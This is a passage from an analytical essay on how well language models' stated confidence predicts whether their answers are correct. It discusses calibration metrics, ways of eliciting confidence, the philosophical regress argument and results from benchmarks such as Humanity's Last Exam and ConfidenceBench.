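The system that always reports 90% confidence and the one that reports either 98% or 58% both have a perfect ECE. But for a user who loses 20 times as much from a mistake as they gain from a success, the first is worth nothing and the second is worth 464 units. Calibration alone doesn't help anyone choose between answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing with simulated data, where a method that always stated the average success rate had an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. The paper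 concludes that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because a system can get the best possible ECE without stating the true chance that each answer is correct.

The Brier score does separate the two systems. It can be split into three parts, using a formula from weather forecasting that Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, apply to language models:

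Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between the success rate at each confidence level and the overall success rate. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, and is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for all three systems. Always saying 99% adds 0.0081 of calibration error, and always saying 90% adds none. The system that says 98% or 58% also has no calibration error, and its resolution of 0.0256 lowers its score to 0.0644.

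Ghosh and colleagues found a real case in which the worse of two confidence measures had the better ECE. They tested small language models from the Qwen2.5 family and compared stated confidence with sampling agreement, which is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, against 0.068 for sampling agreement. But stated confidence had only half the resolution and a worse Brier score, at 0.171 against 0.147. Its ECE was low largely because it stayed near the models' average accuracy.

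Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. A fourth system might give 99% where the third gives 98%, and 97% where the third gives 58%. Its ECE would be about 0.09, as bad as that of the system that always gives 99%. A user with *L* = 20 who took its figures at face value would act on every answer and lose 1,100 units. But a user who had learned from a test that the answers marked 97% are right only 58% of the time could ignore them and gain the full 464. No such correction is possible for the system that always gives 99%, because subtracting nine points only turns it into the one that always gives 90%.

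The force of the argument against reliance, that models' reports are "not accurate enough", depends heavily on the kind of inaccuracy. Users can correct for exaggerated confidence if they know the size of the exaggeration at each confidence level, but they can't correct for confidence that is the same for right and wrong answers.

A more direct approach is to measure how useful the reports are for decisions. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) proposes such a score, which accounts for both calibration and informativeness and uses an oracle as its standard. In the example, an oracle that knew which answers were right would gain 900 units, so a user who gains 464 gets just over half of what is possible. But any such figure depends on the stakes, and at *L* = 60 it would be zero.

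### Calibrated on which questions

Calibration is measured over a particular set of questions. Suppose a model always reports 90% confidence and gets 99% of geography questions right but only 81% of legal ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is right 90% of the time and so perfectly calibrated, even though it is underconfident by nine points in geography and overconfident by nine in law. If three-quarters of the questions are about law, the same model is overconfident by 4.5 points overall. Suppose a lawyer gains one unit by acting on a right answer and loses five by acting on a wrong one. Acting is worthwhile only if the answer has more than about an 83% chance of being right. A lawyer who trusted the 90% figure would act on every legal answer and lose an average of 14 units per hundred.

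Errors like this do occur. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and estimated the model's confidence from how consistent its answers were. Across all 5,000, the share of right answers at each confidence level was close to that confidence. Calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The model is old and did not state its confidence, but the statistical problem is the same for any kind of score. Researchers call it grouping loss, the error that comes from giving the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. *Beyond calibration* (2022), which measured grouping loss in systems that classify images and text, argues that this error casts doubt on using their scores for decisions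 about individuals.

One remedy, called multicalibration, is to require calibration within each group as well as overall. The groups can overlap, but the method protects only those that somebody thought to list. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) built a predictor of how likely a model's answers were to be right and corrected it topic by topic. Among the computer security answers that it rated 70–80% likely to be right, its average estimate was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% that were right. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

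Adding groups for features of the written reasoning cut the predictor's Brier score by 4.5% to 15% on four sets of questions. In theory, one could keep adding groups until every question had its own, and the confidence would then have to equal the true chance of success on each question. No test could confirm that for a group of only one question.

Discrimination depends on the set of questions too. Suppose the model now gives 99% confidence on every geography question and 81% on every legal one. It is calibrated in both subjects, and its AUROC on the mixed test is 0.75. But the lawyer sees 81% every time, and within law the AUROC is 0.5. A good score on a broad test may show only that a model's confidence is higher on easy subjects than on hard ones, which doesn't help someone who always asks about the same subject.

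Xia and colleagues simulated an extreme version, a method that is given the exact difficulty of each question but ignores the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. They call methods that ignore the answer uninformative in practice, which seems too harsh, since the patient with the rare drug would benefit a lot from hearing that the model often fails on that question. But such a method can't help a user who has received two different answers to the same question and wants to know which to believe.

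### Bins and sample sizes

ECE also depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 91% for half of its answers, of which 97% are right, and 99% for the other half, of which 93% are right. If one bin covers everything from 90% to 100%, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is 0. Adding a boundary at 95% puts each half in its own bin, where confidence and accuracy differ by six points, so ECE is 0.06. Splitting bins can raise ECE but never lower it.

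The effect is large in practice because models use so few figures. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. A small shift in a bin boundary can therefore move many answers at once. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a standard set of exam-style questions, ECE was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. With ten bins that each held the same number of answers, it was 0.051. The measured error for the same answers and reports thus ranged from about 5 to 10 points, depending only on how they were binned. Comparisons were more stable, since the rating scales that Dai and Wang tried ranked in the same order with 10, 15 or 20 bins. *The ACUTE Protocol* describes a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins, but notes that it keeps ECE's other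 main drawbacks.

Checking calibration also takes a lot of answers. To estimate a success rate near *p* to within a margin *m*, with the usual 95% confidence, a tester needs about

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96/*m*)².

Checking a stated 90% to within 2 points takes about 860 answers, and checking it to within 1 point takes about 3,460. All of these must be answers that the model marked 90%. If it marks only one answer in ten that way, the tester needs about 8,600 questions for the 2-point margin.

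High stakes make this harder. At *L* = 20 the user needs better than a 95% chance that an answer is right, so a check has to show that answers marked 98% are right more often than that. If 98 out of 100 such answers are right, the true rate could still be as low as 93%, but if 784 out of 800 are right, it is unlikely to be much below 97%.

Many tests are smaller than this. *ConfidenceBench* has 200 questions, which each model answers three times. Repeating a question shows how much a model's answers vary, but asking a new one is better. If a model gave all 200 answers 90% confidence, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. This is enough to tell very good models from very bad ones, but not to confirm any single level of confidence precisely.

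Small samples also inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model marks 100 answers as 90% confident, the share that are correct will differ from 90% by about 2.4 points on average, by chance. ECE ignores the direction of these differences, so they don't cancel between bins. Ghosh and colleagues found an ECE of 0.036 using about 1,200 answers with usable stated confidence, with an uncertainty range of 0.024 to 0.061. Few individual users could run a check this large, so most would have to rely on someone else's.

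### The regress argument

Asking a model whether its confidence reports are accurate is no substitute for checking them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that the philosopher Thomas Reid thought using reason to prove reason reliable was as ridiculous as finding out whether a man is honest by asking him, which fails because an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

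*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) gives a more exact example. Raymond is visiting an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" and the stranger says yes. But a knave would also say yes, and so would a fool half the time. If the three types are equally common, the answer raises the chance that the stranger is a knight from 33% to only 40%.

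Barnett thinks Raymond's mistake is more general than asking a source about itself. He defends the principle that people are justified in trusting a source on any subject only if they already have justification to believe that it is reliable. Applied to confidence reports, this gives a regress argument:

1. A user should believe a confidence report only if they have some reason to think that such reports are accurate.
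2. Another report from the same model can't provide that reason, because the same question arises about it.
3. So the reason has to come from outside, for example from comparing the model's past reports with the truth.
4. So a confidence report can't be a user's first ground for relying on a model.

Some philosophers, whom Barnett calls credulists, reject the first step. They think people can sometimes be justified in trusting a source whose reliability is still open to question. This may be right about a stranger who gives directions, but it helps less with chatbots, because many users have heard enough about them to have a reason to think them unreliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one plausible view is that someone with such a reason can't remove the doubt by appealing to the same source.

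Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because testers check a model's answers against textbooks, which need checking too. This regress leads to what philosophers call the problem of the criterion: one must know which beliefs are true before one can know which sources are reliable, and vice versa. According to the encyclopedia's article, no solution is fully satisfactory. But the argument about chatbots doesn't depend on solving the problem. It assumes only that a source in doubt should have support from one that is not. A pharmacology textbook can provide that support for anyone who isn't also sceptical about textbooks.

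The argument therefore seems sound, but it may also seem to make confidence reports redundant. If a user has to start from outside tests, and these show that the model is right 90% of the time, the user already has a reason to rely on it without a confidence report.

The reply is that an overall success rate applies equally to every answer, whereas a confidence report can show which track record applies to a particular answer. Suppose the testers also recorded the confidence the model reported each time, and found that answers marked 98% were right 98% of the time and those marked 58% were right 58% of the time. When a new answer is marked 58%, the user knows which record applies without having to take the model's word for anything. They are using the report much as BonJour's outside observer uses Norman, as an instrument whose readings somebody has checked against the facts. Colours would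 work as well as numbers if 98% of the answers marked green and 58% of those marked red had turned out right.

If a model reports 90% confidence in every answer, its reports tell the user nothing about a particular answer beyond the model's overall accuracy. A record based on testers' questions may not apply to the user's, and a record of 50 answers is too short to establish much. But where a long record exists on similar questions, the user can learn more about an answer from the record and the confidence report together than from either alone.

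This is a problem for the argument's second premise, that the model's report is the only sign available to a user who can't check the answer. The regress argument implies that the report isn't yet a usable sign for a user with no outside evidence about the model. If the user has such evidence, that evidence is another sign. The premise would be more defensible if it said that the report is the only sign that differs from one answer to the next.

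## How models are asked for their confidence

The argument's second premise treats the model's own report as a single thing. In fact testers have at least seven ways of getting a confidence figure from a model, and some of the figures are not reports. Suppose a user asks how many milligrams of a drug are in a standard tablet, and the model answers 50. A tester who wants to know how confident the model is could use any of these methods:

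| Method | Sample prompt | What the tester reads off | Kind of evidence | Works with text alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | "Give your answer and your confidence in it, from 0% to 100%." | The number | Self-report | Yes |
| Words | "Say whether your answer is almost certain, likely, unlikely or almost certainly wrong." | The phrase, converted to a number | Self-report | Yes |
| Several options | "Give your four best guesses and the chance that each is right." | The number beside the top guess | Self-report | Yes |
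| True or false | "Proposed answer: 50 mg. Is this true or false?" | The token probability of "true" | Self-report, measured from outside | Only by asking many times |
| Probability of the answer | The question alone | The token probabilities of the answer's own words | Outside measurement | No |
| Sampling agreement | The question alone, asked ten times | The share of answers with the same meaning | Outside measurement | Yes |
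| Answer or abstain | "A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −20, and 'I don't know' 0." | Whether the model answers | Self-report | Yes |

### What each method reads off

A model can state a percentage before, with or after its answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for the percentage first, with the instruction "DO NOT solve the problem". This percentage can only apply to the question, not to a particular answer. A low one might be a sign that the model often gets tablet strengths wrong, but it can't show whether a strength of 50 is more likely to be correct than 25.

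When a model states its confidence in words, the tester has to convert them into numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) sets the conversion in its prompt, which lists ten phrases with their ranges, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). This is in effect a percentage scale with labels. If the model hedges in its own words, the tester has to find another way to decide what probability "probably" stands for.

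Asking for several guesses at once prompts the model to divide its confidence among them. Only one of 50, 25 and 100 can be right, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 100%. When the tester asks about each option separately, the total can exceed that. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models each of the four options in a multiple-choice question, one at a time, as if the model had given it. Total confidence across the four options averaged at least 198% with every method they tried, and about 315% with one.

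In the true-or-false method, which researchers call P(True), the tester asks the model a question and reads the probabilities it assigns to the next word instead of relying on the wording of its reply. If "true" gets 0.70 and "false" 0.20, P(True) is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.20), or about 78%. Schwartz asked ChatGPT much the same question about *Varghese*, but he saw only the reply, and a yes could have come from a probability of 99% or 55%. Someone without access to the probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times and calculating the share of yeses.

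A tester can estimate a model's confidence without asking about it by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens, or pieces of text, in its answer. An answer made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 gets 68%. The result depends on the wording as well as the claim. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, note that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer but divide the probability between them. Lettered options avoid this because each answer is a single letter. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". The sentence is false but can have a high probability because each word follows naturally from the ones before it.

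Sampling agreement gets round differences in wording by counting meanings. The tester asks the question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of words, and groups the answers. Suppose seven replies out of ten say "50 mg", "fifty milligrams" or "0.05 g", two say 25 mg and one says 100 mg. Agreement on 50 mg is then 70%. A related measure, semantic entropy, uses all the groups:

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*,

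where *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*. It is 0 when all ten answers agree, 0.80 in this example and 2.30 when all ten differ.

When a model is offered the chance to abstain, the penalty for a mistake helps show how confident it is. As in the opening example, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty. A model that answers when a mistake loses 5 points but declines when it loses 20 has in effect put its confidence between 83% and 95%. This assumes that the model's choices respond correctly to the penalty, which exists only as words in the prompt. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also had models make an A-or-B choice about abstaining. If a prompt of this kind names no penalty, the choice is harder to interpret because nobody has told the model how sure it needs to be.

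Sampling agreement counts against the second premise, even in the narrower version, which says that the model's report of its confidence is the only sign of reliability that differs from one answer to the next. A user who sees only text can ask the same question in five new conversations and compare the replies. How far they agree also differs from answer to answer, and it isn't something the model has said about itself. This check helps less if the model often repeats its mistakes.

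### Comparisons of methods

The early studies disagreed about which method to prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities to multiple-choice options and could judge their own answers fairly well with P(True), although they tended to overrate them. Most of the tests in that study used models that had not been trained with feedback. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models that had been. They found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' probabilities, which they estimated from ten samples. Asking ChatGPT for four guesses instead of one cut its ECE on science questions from 0.234 to 0.065. Xiong and colleagues found that most stated confidence figures fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and that no method was consistently the best.

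Newer comparisons haven't settled the matter. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same trivia questions and compared methods that need no extra training. Confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three further samples. The models often repeated their mistakes, so a user who relied on every answer that all three samples matched would have accepted four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

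These figures are rough because there were so few errors. The test also put sampling agreement at a disadvantage, since three samples allow only four scores and the researchers matched answers by text rather than meaning.

Grouping sampled answers by meaning did best on average among the methods that Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. One of their three tests was SimpleQA, a set of hard, short factual questions of which GPT-5-mini gets only about 20% right. In one condition they just asked the question, and in another they also told the model to hedge when uncertain. To score the hedges, they trained a small network on people's ratings of hedged sentences, and its estimates were typically within about 7 points of the average rating. The figures below are AUROCs from SimpleQA, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

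| Model | Plain question | Told to hedge | Stated number | Samples grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

GPT-5's confidence numbers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its hedges hardly did. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern. If a tester had used only one method, that choice would have determined which model seemed to have useful confidence. The scores count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so part of the benefit of telling a model to hedge may come from extra refusals.

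These are all older models, and the ranking of methods may well be different for current ones. But anyone who argues the third premise, that models' reports are not accurate enough, has to specify which reports they mean.

### Rewording the question

The wording of the request matters even within one method. Before asking their small models for confidence in several formats, Ghosh and colleagues decided that a correlation of at least 0.60 between formats would count as stable. The correlation between two of the formats was 0.126, so an answer's score in one barely predicted its score in the other.

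Larger models seem to report steadier confidence, though not steady enough for every purpose. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked again for the chance that it was right, then separately for the chance that it was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. Compared with the original question, confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 80%. That threshold is close to the 83% confidence a user needs when a mistake does five times as much harm as a success does good. The wording of the question would have changed up to one decision in eleven.

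Some of this movement may be random rather than caused by the wording. When a Claude model rated its confidence on the same question several times in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), its ratings typically varied by about 2 points on one set of questions and by 13 on another. A tester therefore needs to repeat the original wording as well as try new ones. Meyer and colleagues turned randomness off for DeepSeek's ratings but couldn't for Sonnet's, so the DeepSeek result is better evidence that wording matters.

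*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It had models read the complete reasoning behind an answer and then give a score, under three different instructions. Although the reasoning was identical each time, how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones depended on the instruction. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that the value of having a model check its own answer depends on the task, the model family and the prompt, but it tried only two variants of the wording.

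Xia and colleagues found that confidence stayed very stable when they reworded the instruction to answer, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They did not reword the request for confidence, so their finding does not contradict the previous point. Their more worrying result is that stated confidence changed little when the answer itself changed. On science questions, a model's stated confidence differed by only about 3 points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On a harder set of questions, the figure was 7 points. For P(True), the figures were 18 and 25. If a model gives 50 mg as the answer in one conversation and 25 mg in another, the stated percentages may do little to show which is right.

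### Answers presented as the model's own

A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with an answer, placing the answer either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's own reply, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with words. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, where the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

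The researchers placed each of the four options in the model's reply in turn, so "own" refers only to an answer's position in the conversation, and the models had not chosen most of these answers. The researchers suggest that a model treats any answer in that position as one it must have had reason to give. If the models were flattering the user, one would expect the opposite result. But the percentage prompts also differed in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", which could explain some of the gap in the percentages.

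The paper recommends presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This lowered the calibration error, but so would lowering an overconfident model's confidence in every answer, which wouldn't help a user choose between answers. The change may do more than that, because the model gave one group of wrong answers almost no confidence when they were presented as the user's and up to 60% when they seemed to be its own. Xiong and colleagues had tried a similar idea in 2023, asking about an answer in a separate chat, because people often find other people's mistakes easier to spot than their own.

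People usually type "are you sure?" directly after the model's answer, the position that produced the higher confidence. Pasting the answer into a new conversation and asking whether it is right takes little effort and is probably better.

### What "very likely" means

Hedges in ordinary language are useful only if readers know roughly how much confidence they stand for. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected people's ratings of 115 hedges from earlier studies. They estimated GPT-4o's values by finding the numbers that best predicted whether its answers to science questions were right. People put "very likely" at 85%, while GPT-4o's value was 36%. People put "almost certain" at 92%, while GPT-4o's value was 68%, below its 71% for "I think".

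The individual values are too coarse to take literally. "Likely" came out at exactly 0%, and "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all got the same figure. The method also can't distinguish an unusual use of a word from overconfidence. A person who says "very likely" and is right a third of the time may mean what everyone else means by it but be a poor judge. This makes little difference to a reader, who would be wrong to take the phrase at its usual value in either case.

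If a model used hedges consistently, even in its own way, readers could learn what each one meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions, measuring confidence by sampling agreement. They estimated the usual level of agreement for each hedging phrase, then checked the estimate against new sentences containing that phrase. The estimates were off by 8 to 16 points on average, depending on the model, for the same kind of question, and by 12 to 29 points for different kinds.

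Most models kept their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when the researchers left out sentences with no hedge. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but usually not much from which hedge it uses.

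People also differ in how they interpret words for probability. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. An average rating is therefore a poor guide to how one patient would read a phrase, though it is a reasonable guide to how a crowd would.

### Testing for ordinary use

People who ask a model about a tablet rarely ask for its confidence as a percentage. Yet Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on how models put uncertainty into words and found that 61% of the methods used numbers, while only 19% worked hedges naturally into the answer. The "plain question" column in the table above is closest to ordinary use, and there the hedges of GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick were no better than chance. GPT-5's stated numbers were much better, but they don't help users who never ask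 for them.

Testers therefore have two things to find out. The first is whether ordinary answers already contain a useful sign of confidence. To test this, they must ask the question as a user would, without mentioning confidence, and score the hedges by how readers interpret them. The conversation around the question should also be realistic. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. The roles changed whether the models expressed uncertainty, whether they used words or numbers, and how well calibrated they were. In the role of a citizen addressing a monarch, the models almost always expressed some uncertainty, but in a neutral setting they often expressed none.

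Testers should also check whether asking a model for its confidence gives users a useful sign of whether its answer is right. They should first collect an answer in the ordinary way and then ask about that answer. Including the request for confidence in the original question may change the answer, and the test would then no longer cover the answers people normally get. The model version, the settings, the exact wording of the request and the answer's place in the conversation all have to stay the same, because changing any of them can change the confidence figure.

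The answers must also be marked correctly. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, automatic marking counted 14 of DeepSeek's 100 answers as wrong. On inspection, four of those were right and one concerned a disputed question. Marking a right answer wrong makes justified confidence look like overconfidence, and with only nine real errors, a few marking mistakes can change the result considerably.

A good result from this kind of test applies only to the procedure that produced it. To rely on it, a user would have to ask the tested model the same confidence question, word for word and at the same point in the conversation.

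## How accurate stated confidence is in tests

The third premise of the argument against reliance is that models' confidence reports are not accurate enough. In the main tests, testers ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. The results are therefore evidence about percentages given on request, not about the hedges in ordinary replies. They differ widely. On one set of questions, the most accurate model's confidence is off by about 40 points, while on another the best models are off by about 7. Much of the difference comes from how the testers chose the questions.

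### Questions that earlier models failed

The worst results come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the research organisation Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the two organisations and their contributors, reports that nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions. Two in five are about mathematics, and others are about very specific facts, such as how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

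The calibration error reported for *Humanity's Last Exam* is a variant of expected calibration error (ECE). It is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, so large gaps count for more. When the exam launched, models had calibration errors above 80 points and got fewer than 10% of the questions right. In early December 2026, the top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39 points, and the second had 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20 points.

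Part of this fall comes from rising accuracy alone. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have an error of 100 minus its accuracy, so its error would shrink as its accuracy rose. The last column of the table gives that figure for comparison. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview come from the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which lists results from February 2026.

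| Model or entry | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Second place, December 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| First place, December 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

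GPT-4o's calibration error was 8 points lower than it would have been if the model had always stated 100% confidence. For the first-place entry the difference was only 6 points, so its lower error probably comes mostly from answering more questions correctly. The second-place entry got 46.5% right, and its average confidence was at most about 67%, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the calibration error. An average of 67% would still be too high, but far below 100%.

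Calibration on *Humanity's Last Exam* has not improved steadily. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that those two models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors. By August 2025, the lowest error on Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam was 34, for a model that answered only 20% of the questions correctly. Sixteen months later, the leaderboard lists errors for 53 entries, and only the second-place entry has an error below 34. The third- and fifth-place entries both have errors of 51. Sonnet 5.5, in fourth place with 46.1% accuracy, has no error listed.

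A more serious problem with using these figures to support the third premise is that the questions were selected in a way that favours findings of overconfidence. The organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions qualified. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 10,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 9,000 right. If testers keep only the 1,000 it missed and ask them again, it will probably repeat most of its wrong answers with the same confidence. It will then look very overconfident, even though its confidence matched its accuracy on the full set.

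The organisers acknowledge that the low accuracy is "partially by design", and the same is true of the high calibration errors. The screening should affect later models less because they were not used in it, though they may share some of the earlier models' misconceptions. Some of the apparent improvement since 2025 may therefore come from testing models that were not used to select the questions. The developers of later models also had access to the questions.

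Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the error. According to the encyclopedia article, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Those subjects make up only 18% of the exam, so this would affect at most about 5% of all questions, which is too few to explain an error of 39 points.

The exam is good evidence of how accurate stated confidence is on questions that strong models have already answered wrongly. A researcher working at the edge of a specialised field may often ask questions like that. Someone who wants to know the usual strength of a common tablet probably doesn't, and for that person the exam's figures make stated confidence look much less accurate than it is.

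### A test with more varied questions

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, has 200 private multiple-choice questions of four kinds. Some require an exact calculation, some ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and some describe a physical situation, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom. The rest are about facts that nobody could work out without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, so a model should be able to tell that it is guessing.

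Two models tied for the best Brier score, at 0.103. Five of the fifteen did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of the calibrated guesser. That guesser gets three-quarters of its answers wrong, so it is more useful to compare each model with a report that always states the model's average accuracy. The last column gives the Brier score of such a report.

| Who answered | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if always stating own accuracy |
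|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models' reports were clearly more accurate than this comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were no better, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were far worse. Someone who relied on Flash-Lite's percentages would have estimated its chances of being right less accurately than someone who knew only that it was right 55% of the time. Flash-Lite was also one of the newest models in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good reports. The larger models in each generation generally scored better, which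 made size a better guide than release date.

The human tester was a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. The difference between 0.105 and 0.103 is smaller than the models' variation between runs, so the tester did about as well as the best models. The tester's confidence also improved on the constant report by more than any model's did. One volunteer is not much evidence about people in general, but the result is slight evidence against the idea that models are only as badly calibrated as people are.

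Some of the good scores may come from recognising which kind of question is being asked. The tester got 92% of the spatial questions right but only 28% of the unknowable ones, so stating 92% confidence on every spatial question and 28% on every unknowable one would have separated the easy questions from the hard ones quite well. That is useful on a mixed test, but less so for a user whose questions are all of one kind. Strong models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They usually stated 25% but guessed right far more often than that, perhaps because the options gave something away.

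### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

On most tests, models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists found this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues, of Berkeley and the University of Southern California, looked for it in eleven models. They registered their main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable one afterwards.

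The models were overconfident by 9 points on average, but this varied widely between question sets. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

The simplest explanation is that difficulty changes accuracy more than it changes confidence. If a model's accuracy falls from 95% on easy questions to 50% on hard ones, while its confidence falls only from 90% to 70%, it is underconfident by 5 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 20 on the hard ones. A test's average overconfidence therefore depends heavily on its share of hard questions.

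The researchers wrote LifeEval, the test about ages at death, to vary the difficulty without changing the subject. They varied the person's sex, the age already reached and the margin allowed for error. They took the true chance of success from US government life tables, so they could measure a question's difficulty without using the models' results. They compared five models sold as reasoning models, which write out working before they answer, with six chat models.

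| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with the true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Extra overconfidence for each 10-point rise in difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The two groups were about equally accurate, so the reasoning models were not better calibrated because they knew more. The confidence of Claude Haiku 3, the worst of the chat models, barely changed as questions got harder, so its overconfidence grew by 10 points for every 10-point rise in difficulty. For the same rise, the overconfidence of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, grew by half a point.

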